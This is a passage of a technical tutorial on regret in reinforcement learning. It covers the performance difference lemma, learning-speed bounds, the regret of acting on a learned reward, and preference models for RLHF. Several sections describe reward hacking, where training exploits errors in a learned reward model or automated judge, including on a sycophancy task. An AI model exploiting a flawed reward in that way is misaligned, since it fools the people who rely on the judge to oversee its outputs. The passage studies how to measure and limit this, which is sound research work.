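Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, use "regret" for a quantity measured at each step, which they distinguish from the cumulative regret of online learning. It also differs from −A*, because it is V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data. Their values also include a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Without the penalty, a random agent's step towards the goal from the third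 cell of the walled corridor has an A* of 0 but a regret of −3 − (−11) = 8, because the agent will probably waste time later.

### The performance difference lemma

A policy falls short of optimal because it sometimes takes actions with negative A*. The performance difference lemma makes this exact by expressing policy regret as a sum of action regrets. Kakade and Langford proved a more general version, for any two policies π' and π:

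V^{π'}(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E_{π'}( A^π(s₀, a₀) + γ A^π(s₁, a₁) + γ² A^π(s₂, a₂) + … )

The subscript π' means the average is over paths the agent takes when it follows π'. The advantages are relative to π. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits the lemma to Howard's 1960 work.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) contains a short proof:

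1. For a given state and action, A^π(s_t, a_t) is the average of r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) over the possible next states. This is the reward after potential-based shaping with V^π as the potential.
2. When we add these terms along a path, each discounted for its delay, the values of all intermediate states cancel, just as the potentials did. The sum of the first n terms is the discounted reward so far, minus V^π(s₀), plus γⁿV^π(s_n).
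3. In a discounted task with bounded rewards, the last term vanishes as n grows. The rewards average to V^{π'}(s₀) because π' chooses the actions. This leaves V^{π'}(s₀) − V^π(s₀).

Now let the policy that supplies the advantages be optimal, so that A^π becomes A*, and let π stand for the policy that the agent follows. Reversing the signs gives

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E_π( Σ_t γ^t ( −A*(s_t, a_t) ) )

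Policy regret is therefore the expected discounted sum of −A* along the policy's path. In terms of the occupancy measure η^π, it equals Σ_{s,a} η^π(s, a) ( −A*(s, a) ).

We can check this in the corridor. Suppose the agent starts three cells from the goal, takes one step away and then walks straight to the goal. It takes five steps, so it gets −5, while V* is −3. Its regret is 2. The first step has an A* of −2 and the other four have 0, so the sum of −A* is also 2. (This policy does different things on its two visits to the third cell, so the state has to include the time step.)

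The random policy in the walled corridor is a harder test. From the third cell, its average return is −12 and the optimal return is −3, so its regret is 9. It steps away from the goal on half of its visits to each cell. Using the visits and A* values in the table, the expected sum of −A* is ½ × (2 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 6 × 1), which is also 9.

If π' is optimal and π is the random policy, the lemma also gives the same regret as the sum of A^π along the optimal path. This path visits the third, second and first cells once each, where a step towards the goal has an A^π of 1, 3 and 5 respectively. These again add up to 9. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses this version in its convergence proofs.

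Without a discount, the lemma also requires the expected optimal value of the agent's state to approach zero over time. This happens when the agent is certain to reach a terminal state in finite expected time and values are bounded. The lemma fails in the earlier maze with no penalty per step, where a robot that walks in circles forever has a policy regret of 1 but never takes an action with negative A*.

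### Improving a policy with A^π

The general lemma also explains why improving a policy can be difficult. If an agent knows A^π and switches to actions with positive advantages in every state, the lemma guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. In practice the agent has only estimates of A^π, so the change may be good in some states and bad in others. The result then depends on how often the new policy visits each state, which the agent doesn't know until it has tried the policy.

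Kakade and Langford solved this by changing the policy gradually. Their agent follows a new policy π' with probability α at each step and the old policy π otherwise. For small α, it still visits each state about as often as before. The gain is roughly proportional to α times the average advantage of the actions that π' chooses, measured over the states that π visits. The error from the change in visits grows only as α². If the average advantage is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, while α = 1 may make the policy much worse. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that the lemma is also the basis of Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update.

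A policy that seems to have little room for improvement can nevertheless be far from optimal. Its regret depends on A^π in the states that an optimal policy visits, and the agent may almost never see those states. Kakade and Langford give the example of a chain of states in which two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. With a chain of length 50, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then, every reward is zero, and so is any sensible estimate of the gradient. They recommend starting episodes from a wide range of states, which is possible only if the task allows it.

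### How action gaps affect the speed of learning

Researchers who study how fast agents learn usually measure cumulative regret. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) considers an agent that knows the rewards but has to learn the transitions. Before each episode, the algorithm runs value iteration on the transitions it has estimated so far and adds a bonus to the value of each action. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Under this principle, called optimism, an action that looks good either is good or gives the agent data that correct the estimate.

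Azar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret over K episodes satisfies

Regret(K) ≤ 30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4H^{3/2}√(KL)

- H is the number of steps in each episode. There is no discount, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- S and A are here the numbers of states and actions.
- T = KH is the total number of steps.
- δ is the probability, chosen in advance, with which the bound may fail.
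- L = ln(5HSAT/δ), which grows very slowly with T.

When T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H, the bound grows as √(HSAT), apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. Since total regret grows with the square root of K, average regret per episode falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

The bound is informative about this rate but not about a typical learner's actual regret. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds KH, the most any agent could lose, until the agent has completed about 7 billion episodes.

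The bound also holds for every task of a given size, however small or large its action gaps are. The gaps matter because, by the performance difference lemma, cumulative regret is the sum of each action's gap times the expected number of times the agent takes it. Consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions with noisy rewards, one of which is worse by Δ. The noise in an average of n observations shrinks as 1/√n, so the agent needs roughly 1/Δ² tries to tell the actions apart. Each try of the worse action costs Δ, so finding out costs about 1/Δ in total. If the agent makes 10,000 choices:

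- A gap of 0.1 costs about 10, because the agent soon notices the difference.
- A gap of 0.01 costs about 100, because noticing it takes the whole run.
- A gap of 0.001 costs at most 10, even if the agent never notices it.

The worst gap for a run of n choices is thus about 1/√n, and it produces regret of about √n, which is why the worst-case bound contains a square root. If the gaps stay fixed while the run gets longer, the agent eventually identifies the better actions and its regret grows much more slowly.

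In a decision process with many steps, it is harder to tell whether an action is suboptimal, since that depends on the values of the states that may follow. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, nevertheless prove a bound of this kind for an optimistic algorithm called StrongEuler. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every K,

Regret(K) ≤ C log(MT/δ) × ( Σ_{(s,a) in Z_sub} H³/gap(s, a) + H³|Z_opt|/gap_min + H⁴SA max(S, H) log(MH/gap_min) )

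H, S, A, K, T and δ have the same meaning as before. The other symbols are:

- gap(s, a) is the smallest value of V* − Q* for that state and action at any step of the episode. The values depend on the step because the number of steps remaining is different.
- Z_sub is the set of state-action pairs that are suboptimal at every step. Z_opt contains the pairs that are optimal at some step, and |Z_opt| is their number.
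- gap_min is the smallest gap above zero in the whole task.
- M = (SAH)², and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the task.

The number of steps T appears only inside a logarithm. When T increases from a million to 100 million, √T grows tenfold, but log T grows by a third. For short runs, the worst-case rate can be the better guarantee. Simchowitz and Jamieson also prove a combined bound that covers both cases.

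The paper shows that the sum over Z_sub is close to unavoidable. For any set of gaps below H/8, there is a task in which every algorithm that does reasonably well on all tasks has regret of at least order log T times the sum of H²/gap over the suboptimal actions. This leaves a factor of H between the two results, and the paper leaves open which is correct.

The term with gap_min comes partly from optimism. Simchowitz and Jamieson construct a two-step task in which one state has a tiny gap ε and every other gap is at least ½. The sum of the inverse gaps is of order S + 1/ε, but the optimistic algorithms of the time have regret of order S/ε because their bonuses make them explore more than necessary.

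## The regret of acting on a learned reward

The agents in those learning bounds know or observe the true rewards, so their regret per episode shrinks as they gain experience. An agent trained on a learned reward r̂ can solve its task perfectly and still have regret, because it has solved a different task. Let π̂ be a policy that is optimal under r̂. Its loss is its policy regret under the true reward r:

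regret of r̂ = V*_r(s₀) − V^π̂_r(s₀)

If several policies are optimal under r̂, their regrets can differ. For example, if r̂ is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal under it, including the one with the highest regret.

The agent also has its own forecast of how well it will do, V*_r̂(s₀), but this forecast doesn't reveal the regret. The robot that crosses the flower bed shows this, as do the two cases of the risky choice in which the true winning payment is 11.

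| Case | Forecast V*_r̂ | What the agent gets, V^π̂_r | Best possible, V*_r | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r̂ omits the flowers | −3 | −7 | −5 | 2 |
| r̂ puts the payment at 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r̂ puts the payment at 15 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a learned payment of 9, "safe" looks optimal. The agent correctly forecasts a reward of 0, but its regret is 0.5 because r̂ underrates an action it never takes. With a learned payment of 15, the forecast is far too high, but the agent still makes the best choice. The forecast error depends only on reward errors along the agent's own path, while regret also depends on the optimal path.

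### When the reward error is small everywhere

Suppose that r̂ differs from r by at most ε for every state and action, and that γ is below 1. The regret is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The proof moves from r to r̂ and back:

1. For any fixed policy, changing every reward by at most ε changes the return by at most ε/(1 − γ). An optimal policy π* for r therefore has a value under r̂ of at least V*_r − ε/(1 − γ).
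2. Under r̂, π̂ is at least as good as π*. So V^π̂_r̂ is also at least V*_r − ε/(1 − γ).
3. Moving π̂ back from r̂ to r costs at most another ε/(1 − γ). So V^π̂_r is at least V*_r − 2ε/(1 − γ).

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose an agent chooses once between two loops that it can never leave, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 0.8. If r̂ assigns 0.9 to both, the agent may choose the worse loop. With γ = 0.99 it then loses 0.2 × 100 = 20, which equals the bound 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99).

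In an undiscounted task with H steps, the same proof bounds the regret by 2εH. When the agent decides how long the episode lasts, the regret may have no bound, as in the undiscounted corridor, where errors above 1 per step can keep the agent inside forever.

The bound can also be much higher than the actual regret. If r̂ = r + 5 in an infinite-horizon discounted task, ε is 5 but the regret is 0. Since π̂ stays optimal when we multiply r̂ by a positive constant or apply potential-based shaping to it, we can make these changes before measuring ε and use the version of r̂ closest to r.

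### Acting on inaccurate action values

Agents often work with an estimate Q̂ of the optimal action values, and it may be wrong even if the reward is right. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if Q̂ is within ε of Q* everywhere, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q̂ loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The performance difference lemma gives a short proof. Let a be the best action in some state and b the one that the agent takes. Then

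Q*(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − ε ≥ Q̂(a) − ε ≥ Q*(a) − 2ε

Each action therefore has a regret of at most 2ε, and the discounted sum of these regrets is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If the agent instead has an inaccurate V but knows the rewards and transitions, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ). This is slightly lower because the error affects only the next state's value, which is discounted by γ.

The bounds for r̂ and Q̂ have the same form, but ε is the error in the reward for r̂ and the error in the action values for Q̂. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.1 can produce an action-value error of 10, and the bound for Q̂ is then 2,000, compared with 20 for r̂. The bound for r̂ is lower because it uses the fact that π̂ is exactly optimal for some reward function, a condition that the action values of a poorly trained agent need not meet.

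An agent can't measure its distance from V* directly, but Singh and Yee point to a result of Porteus that estimates it from the size of the next update. If applying the Bellman optimality equation changes no value by more than δ, the values are within δ/(1 − γ) of optimal. But an agent trained on r̂ performs the update with r̂, so this check detects errors in the computation but not in the reward. Singh and Yee also warn that an agent may fail completely and still have a small loss. If reaching a goal on the tenth step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.5, an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.002.

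Errors don't matter if they are less than half the gap between the values of the best action and the next best. The best action still has the highest estimate, even if the agent underestimates it and overestimates the next best. Errors below 1 are therefore harmless in the corridor without a far wall, where the gap is 2, as are errors below 0.25 in the risky choice, where the gap is 0.5. For example, a learned payment of 10.6 lowers the estimated value of the risk from 0.5 to 0.3, and the agent still takes it.

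A learned payment of 9 lowers the estimate by 1, enough to make the agent switch. The agent loses 0.5, well below the bound of 2, and would lose the same amount with a learned payment of 9.9 or −1,000. Regret jumps when the ranking of two actions changes and otherwise stays flat. The regret from an error therefore depends on how many states have small gaps between action values. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a margin condition, which limits how common small gaps are, to obtain a tighter bound on the excess harm from a learned policy.

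### Accurate on the data and wrong elsewhere

All these bounds require r̂ to be accurate in every state, but fitting r̂ to data gives at best a small average error over that data. In the flower-bed example, r̂ had no error on the dataset.

We can see which errors matter by writing returns in terms of the occupancy measure η:

regret of r̂ ≤ Σ_{s,a} ( η^π*(s, a) − η^π̂(s, a) ) ( r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) )

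The right side exceeds the left by V^π̂_r̂ − V^π*_r̂, which cannot be negative because π̂ is optimal under r̂. Regret therefore comes from overrating what π̂ does or underrating what π* does. The data do not appear in this formula. To bring them in, let D(s, a) be the share of the data that consists of action a in state s, let ε_D be the average size of the reward error over the data, and let C_π be the largest ratio of η^π(s, a) to D(s, a). Then

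regret of r̂ ≤ ( C_π* + C_π̂ ) ε_D

The coverage coefficient C_π is large when the policy often does things that are rare in the data, and infinite when it does something that the data never contain. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share m of the data, both coefficients are at most 1/(m(1 − γ)), so a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the required accuracy can be unrealistically high. With a million state-action pairs, m is at most one in a million, and for γ = 0.99 this argument guarantees a regret below 1 only if ε_D is below 5 billionths.

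Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours outputs with high learned rewards, and some of these rewards are high by mistake. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls its coverage coefficient an "amplification factor" for the reward model's training error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a language model gives either a good output, with a true reward of 0, or one of K bad outputs, with a true reward of −1. An automated judge, used in place of the true reward, scores the good output 0 and the bad ones above 0. Training maximises the judge's average score minus a penalty for departing from the original model. This multiplies each output's original probability by e^{β × score} and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

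Suppose the original model gives a bad output once in 1,000 attempts and the judge scores bad outputs at 1. On the original model's outputs, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the trained model gives a bad output 96 per cent of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that some of this loss is unavoidable. They consider methods that sample responses from a language model and use an imperfect reward model to choose one. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the language model's responses, and let C be the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π*, where π* is a good policy and π_ref the language model. For any method and any C of at least 16 that the language model allows, there is a case with at most this C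 in which the regret is at least

¼ √(C ε²)

For example, if π* always gives a response that the language model produces once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000. With a mean squared error of 0.001, the regret can then be 0.25 on a scale where the highest reward is at least 1. This is a worst case, since errors on poor responses cause no regret if the reward model still ranks those responses low.

### Collecting better data

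One remedy is to ask people about the behaviour of the policy being trained, as Christiano and colleagues do. If π̂ relies on an overrated action, that action soon appears in the clips and people can correct it. This doesn't help in the risky choice with a learned payment of 9. The agent always plays safe, so no new clip shows the risky action and nobody learns that it pays 11. To correct an underrated action like this one, the data must also cover what π* would do.

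Repeatedly collecting new answers and retraining is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead reweights the existing comparisons to match the current policy. Reweighting adds no information about responses that are absent from the data.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose choosing in advance which outputs experts should label. They consider every reward function within a certain distance of the judge and, for each one, the model that training on it would produce. Their "envelope" distribution selects each output in proportion to the highest probability that any of these models gives it. In the example with 1,000 different bad outputs, labelling about 23,000 outputs drawn from the envelope is enough to correct the judge with 99 per cent probability. With 1.6 million labels on the original model's outputs, the trained model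 still gives a bad output at least 29 per cent of the time, again with 99 per cent probability. The comparison assumes that a label corrects the judge's score only for the exact output labelled. A judge that generalises from similar outputs would need fewer labels in both cases.

In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced exploitation of its errors, while correcting it with samples from the original model did not. The theory depends on the true reward being close to the judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this typically cannot be verified.

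### Pessimism

An agent can also avoid behaviour that the data do not cover. Suppose it knows only that the average error over the data is at most ε_D. The true return of a policy π is then at least its return under r̂ minus C_π ε_D. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves an exact version of this worst case for single responses to prompts. A pessimistic agent chooses the policy for which this lower limit is highest. Its regret has a simple bound:

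1. The chosen policy's true return is at least its own lower limit, which is at least as high as the lower limit for π*.
2. The lower limit for π* is its return under r̂ minus C_π* ε_D.
3. The return of π* under r̂ is at least V*_r(s₀) − C_π* ε_D.

The regret is therefore at most 2C_π* ε_D. Unlike the bound for π̂, this bound has no coefficient for the policy the agent chooses. The data have to cover optimal behaviour but may leave out most bad behaviour. In the flower-bed example, the short cut is missing from the data and its lower limit is −∞, so a pessimistic robot takes the path.

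In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a guarantee of this kind for human preferences. They construct a task with four actions in which an agent that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, for any number of comparisons n above 1. The agent can fail because an action that wins its only comparison by luck can get a very high fitted reward, however many comparisons there are between other actions. In the same task, a pessimistic agent's regret shrinks as 1/√n.

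Their general result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features φ(s, a), and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm finds all weights that fit the comparisons about as well as the best ones do, and rates each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. For one-step tasks, provided that the matrix Σ below is invertible, the regret is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

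C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (κ² n) ) × ‖ Σ^{−1/2} E_s( φ(s, π*(s)) − v ) ‖

- C is a constant, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.
- Σ records how the features of the two options differed across the comparisons. The last factor is large if the optimal actions have features that the comparisons rarely tested.
- v is a reference point, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data.
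- κ = 1/(2 + e^{−b} + e^{b}), where b is the largest size that the model allows for a reward.

Because of κ, larger rewards require more comparisons for the same guarantee, about 870 times as many when b rises from 1 to 5. People almost always prefer a much better option, so their answers give little information about how much better it is. Zhu and colleagues also show that, for tasks with this kind of coverage, no method can improve on the 1/√n rate by more than a constant factor. They extend the upper bound to tasks with many steps, where people compare whole trajectories.

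The algorithm may be impossible to run exactly with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for leaving the original language model serves as a substitute, but in the example above, optimizing the judge's score did harm despite such a penalty. The usual penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. When β = 10, making bad outputs nearly 1,000 times more likely therefore adds a penalty of only about 0.64, while the judge's average score rises by 0.96. A χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself, so with the same weight it would be about 90, far more than the gain in score.

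Huang and colleagues use a χ² penalty to choose among sampled responses. The common method, best-of-N, draws N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In their test on grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy first rose with N and then fell as the method returned more responses that the reward model overrated. The accuracy of their pessimistic method did not fall in this way, and they prove that its regret matches the lower bound above up to constant factors. However, pessimism may penalize an excellent response that is rare in the data so heavily that the agent never gives it.

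### Predicting regret without training a policy

When researchers know r, as in a benchmark, they can measure the regret of r̂ by training a policy on it. This is slow, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than r̂. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but r̂ ranks A first and C above B. The agent goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst outcome.

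Comparing the numbers in r and r̂ directly doesn't work either, since rewards that differ by shaping or scaling can look very different and have the same optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, removes these differences first. It replaces each reward by

r(s, a, s') + E( γ r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γ r(S, A, S') )

where S, A and S' are random states and actions, drawn independently. If shaping lowers r(s, a, s') by Φ(s), it lowers the average of r(s, A, S') by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change. The potential of s' cancels similarly. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The regret is at most

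16 K ‖r‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and the coverage constant K measures how much more often an optimal policy for r or r̂ makes some transition than the chosen distribution does. The guarantee also holds in environments with new transitions, as long as K covers them. But the bound is loose. If all rewards are +1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.1 gives a bound of at least 160, even though no policy can lose more than 200. A large distance also doesn't imply high regret, because every policy is equally good in an environment where actions have no effect.

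Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, obtain both upper and lower bounds on regret by taking the transitions into account. For one of their measures, they shape each reward with the value function V^π of a fixed policy π as the potential and average over next states, which gives the advantage A^π(s, a). They then divide each advantage function by its norm and measure the distance between the results for r and r̂.

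If r̂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the return under r by at most U times the distance between r and r̂ times the range of returns under r (the best policy's return minus the worst's). For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least L times the distance times the range. U and L depend on the environment but not on the rewards. The distance is 0 exactly when r and r̂ rank all policies in the same order. EPIC has no upper bound of this form, because ‖r‖₂ can be large even when all policies have nearly the same return.

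Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for their own measure. In a simulated robot arm, they had to use samples to estimate the distance. Their estimate of the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.9 instead of 0, but the estimates still ranked the reward functions as expected.

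Their guarantee covers a switch between any two policies, including bad ones that no trained agent would follow. The distance can therefore be positive even when an error is harmless. For example, an extra penalty for stepping away from the goal in one cell of a discounted corridor changes only the order of some poor policies.

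## Segment regret as a model of human preference

So far, we have used regret to measure the damage that a learned reward can do. Knox and colleagues use it to model the human comparisons from which the reward is learned. They propose that a person judges a segment by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones.

The corridor without a far wall, where every step has a reward of −1, shows why partial return may be the wrong score. In one clip, the agent walks from five cells away from the goal to three cells away. In another, it walks from three cells away to five. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return preference model predicts that people will choose each half the time. But Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the first, because the agent gets closer to the goal.

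The same thing happens in any task where the reward stays constant until the end. A clip from the middle of a chess game has a partial return of 0 whichever moves it contains, so a blunder that turns a certain win into a certain loss has the same partial return as the best move.

### Regret without chance

Suppose first that every action has only one possible next state. Before step t, the best return the agent can still get is V*(s_t). After the step, it has received r_t and can still get V*(s_{t+1}). The regret of the step is the difference:

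regret_d(step t) = V*(s_t) − ( r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) )

The subscript d stands for "deterministic". The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. For two steps, this is

V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁) + V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)

The value of the middle state cancels. In a segment of n steps all the intermediate values cancel in the same way, which leaves

regret_d(σ) = V*(s₀) − ( partial return of σ + V*(s_n) )

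For the clip that approaches the goal, this gives −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. For the clip that moves away, it gives −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. In a discounted task, the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t and the value of the last state by γ^n.

The formula also shows exactly what partial return leaves out. When we compare two segments, the difference in regret has two parts:

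regret_d(σ₂) − regret_d(σ₁) = ( partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂ ) + ( change in V* over σ₁ − change in V* over σ₂ )

The partial-return model keeps only the first part. In the corridor that part is 0, while the second is 2 − (−2) = 4.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the two parts rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Both clips show a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts in a safe position and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher partial return.

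Suppose a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −1 and ordinary driving 0, and the second car could not have avoided the scrape. The first clip then has a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, because the car could have stayed safe at the start but can no longer avoid a crash by the end. The second has a regret of −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

### Removing luck

The deterministic formula fails when actions have random outcomes. In the risky choice with a winning payment of 11, taking the risk is optimal and V* is 0.5. If the agent takes the risk, the formula gives 0.5 − 11 = −10.5 for a win and 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 for a loss, even though the agent made the same correct decision both times. Playing safe is a mistake, but the formula gives it 0.5, a much better score than for taking the risk and losing.

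Knox and colleagues correct this by measuring the luck in each step and removing it. Before the outcome is known, the action is worth Q*(s_t, a_t). Afterwards, the agent has r_t + V*(s_{t+1}). The luck is the second minus the first, which is 10.5 for the win and −10.5 for the loss. Adding it to the deterministic regret cancels r_t and V*(s_{t+1}), and the regret of a segment becomes

regret(σ) = Σ_t ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ) = Σ_t ( −A*(s_t, a_t) )

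Luck averages to zero over the possible outcomes of a step, so the step's corrected regret is the average of its deterministic regret over those outcomes. When transitions are deterministic, the two regrets are equal. With a discount, each term is again multiplied by γ^t.

| Segment | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Deterministic regret | Corrected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
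| Corridor, from 5 cells away to 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, from 3 cells away to 5 | −2 | −3 | −5 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk taken, agent wins | 11 | 0.5 | 0 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Risk taken, agent loses | −10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The corrected regret is 0 if every action in the segment is optimal, and positive otherwise. The same sum appears in the performance difference lemma, which averages it over all the paths a policy might take. A person comparing clips, however, sees only a short stretch of one path.

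### The regret preference model

The model puts negated regret into the logistic formula:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) ) ) )

In the corridor, the probability of preferring the clip that approaches the goal is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. In the risky choice, the model predicts that people will prefer a lost gamble to the safe action 62 per cent of the time, because gambling was the better decision. Partial return predicts that they will prefer the lost gamble about once in 22,000 comparisons.

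The two models sometimes agree. If two segments start in the same state, V* at the start is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out. If they also end in terminal states, V* at the end is 0 for both. If transitions are also deterministic, only the partial returns are left, and the models make identical predictions. For example, two complete trips to the gate, one across the flower bed and one along the path, have partial returns of −7 and −5 and regrets of 2 and 0. The difference is 2 in both models, so both give a probability of 0.88 that the trip along the path is preferred.

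*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this agreement in its experiments. It uses simulated preferences between whole trajectories so that the results do not depend on whether the simulated person judges clips by partial return or by regret. The agreement fails when chance is involved. For example, winning a gamble and losing it are both complete episodes from the same start. Their partial returns are 11 and −10, but both have zero regret.

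### What the evaluator has to know

To judge a clip by partial return, a person only has to add up the rewards in it. Regret also depends on what could have happened instead, so the person needs some idea of the best available behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when the person has little expertise. They compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that the human demonstrations a program copies are optimal or nearly so. *SP3O* (2026) calls knowledge of the advantage function the regret model's main assumption and proposes a score between partial return and regret that requires less of the evaluator.

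Someone can know exactly what they want and still misjudge regret, because V* depends on the transitions as well as the reward. For example, if a robot's owner has never noticed the path to the gate, they may see nothing wrong with the robot crossing the flowers.

The model also assumes people favor good decisions even when they turn out badly. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but a clip of someone buying the winning ticket may still look attractive. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. For people who judge outcomes, they suggest using deterministic regret in the logistic formula. Deterministic regret counts good and bad luck but still includes the values of the first and last states.

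Finally, the model keeps the assumption that choices follow the logistic formula. The main theoretical result about regret does not need it.

### What unlimited preferences determine

Suppose that people did follow one of these models exactly, and that researchers could ask them as many questions as they liked. Would the answers be enough to find the best policy? Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if they would. Their definition describes an idealised experiment:

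1. Choose a task with a true reward r and discount factor γ, and a segment length n.
2. Build a dataset in which every possible pair of n-step segments appears infinitely often. Draw each answer from the preference model under r and γ.
3. Using the same preference model, find a reward r̂ and discount factor γ̂ that minimise the cross-entropy loss.

The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and every n, any such r̂ and γ̂ have the same set of optimal policies as r and γ. The definition does not require r̂ to equal r.

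Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof requires only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose each with probability ½ when the regrets are equal. These conditions hold for the logistic formula and for people who never make a mistake.

1. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for every pair. So r̂ and r must imply the same probabilities.
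2. A probability above ½ means that the first segment has less regret. So r̂ and r rank all segments in the same order.
3. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones, under r and under r̂.
4. An action is optimal in a state if and only if it appears there in one of these top segments. Any optimal action appears in one, because the agent can take it first and then continue optimally. So the same actions are optimal under r and r̂ in every state.
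5. The optimal policies are those that take only optimal actions, so these are the same as well.

The last step of the argument holds in a discounted task. Knox and colleagues also apply the theorem to undiscounted tasks by setting γ to 1, where that step can fail. In the maze with +1 for escaping and no penalty per move, no action has any regret if the robot can escape from everywhere, so people choose between any two clips at random. A reward of 0 everywhere would produce the same choices, but it would make walking in circles forever optimal, which is the worst policy under the true reward. A penalty for every move, as in the corridor, prevents this.

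The correction for luck matters here too. If people never make mistakes and judge by deterministic regret, they rank the three outcomes of the risky choice as win, safe, loss whether the winning payment is 11 or 9, although the safe action is optimal when the payment is 9.

### Three ways partial return can fail

The partial-return model is not identifiable in general. Knox and colleagues prove this for three situations.

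People who choose the larger partial return without error rank the outcomes of the risky choice as win, safe, loss, whether the reward for winning is 11 or 9. Their answers therefore can't show whether the risk is worth taking, no matter how many are collected. That decision depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and the ranking gives only their order. In utility theory, the answers determine only an ordinal utility function, while choosing between gambles requires a cardinal one. Under regret, the same error-free people would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the reward for winning is 11, and the safe one to both gambling clips if it is 9.

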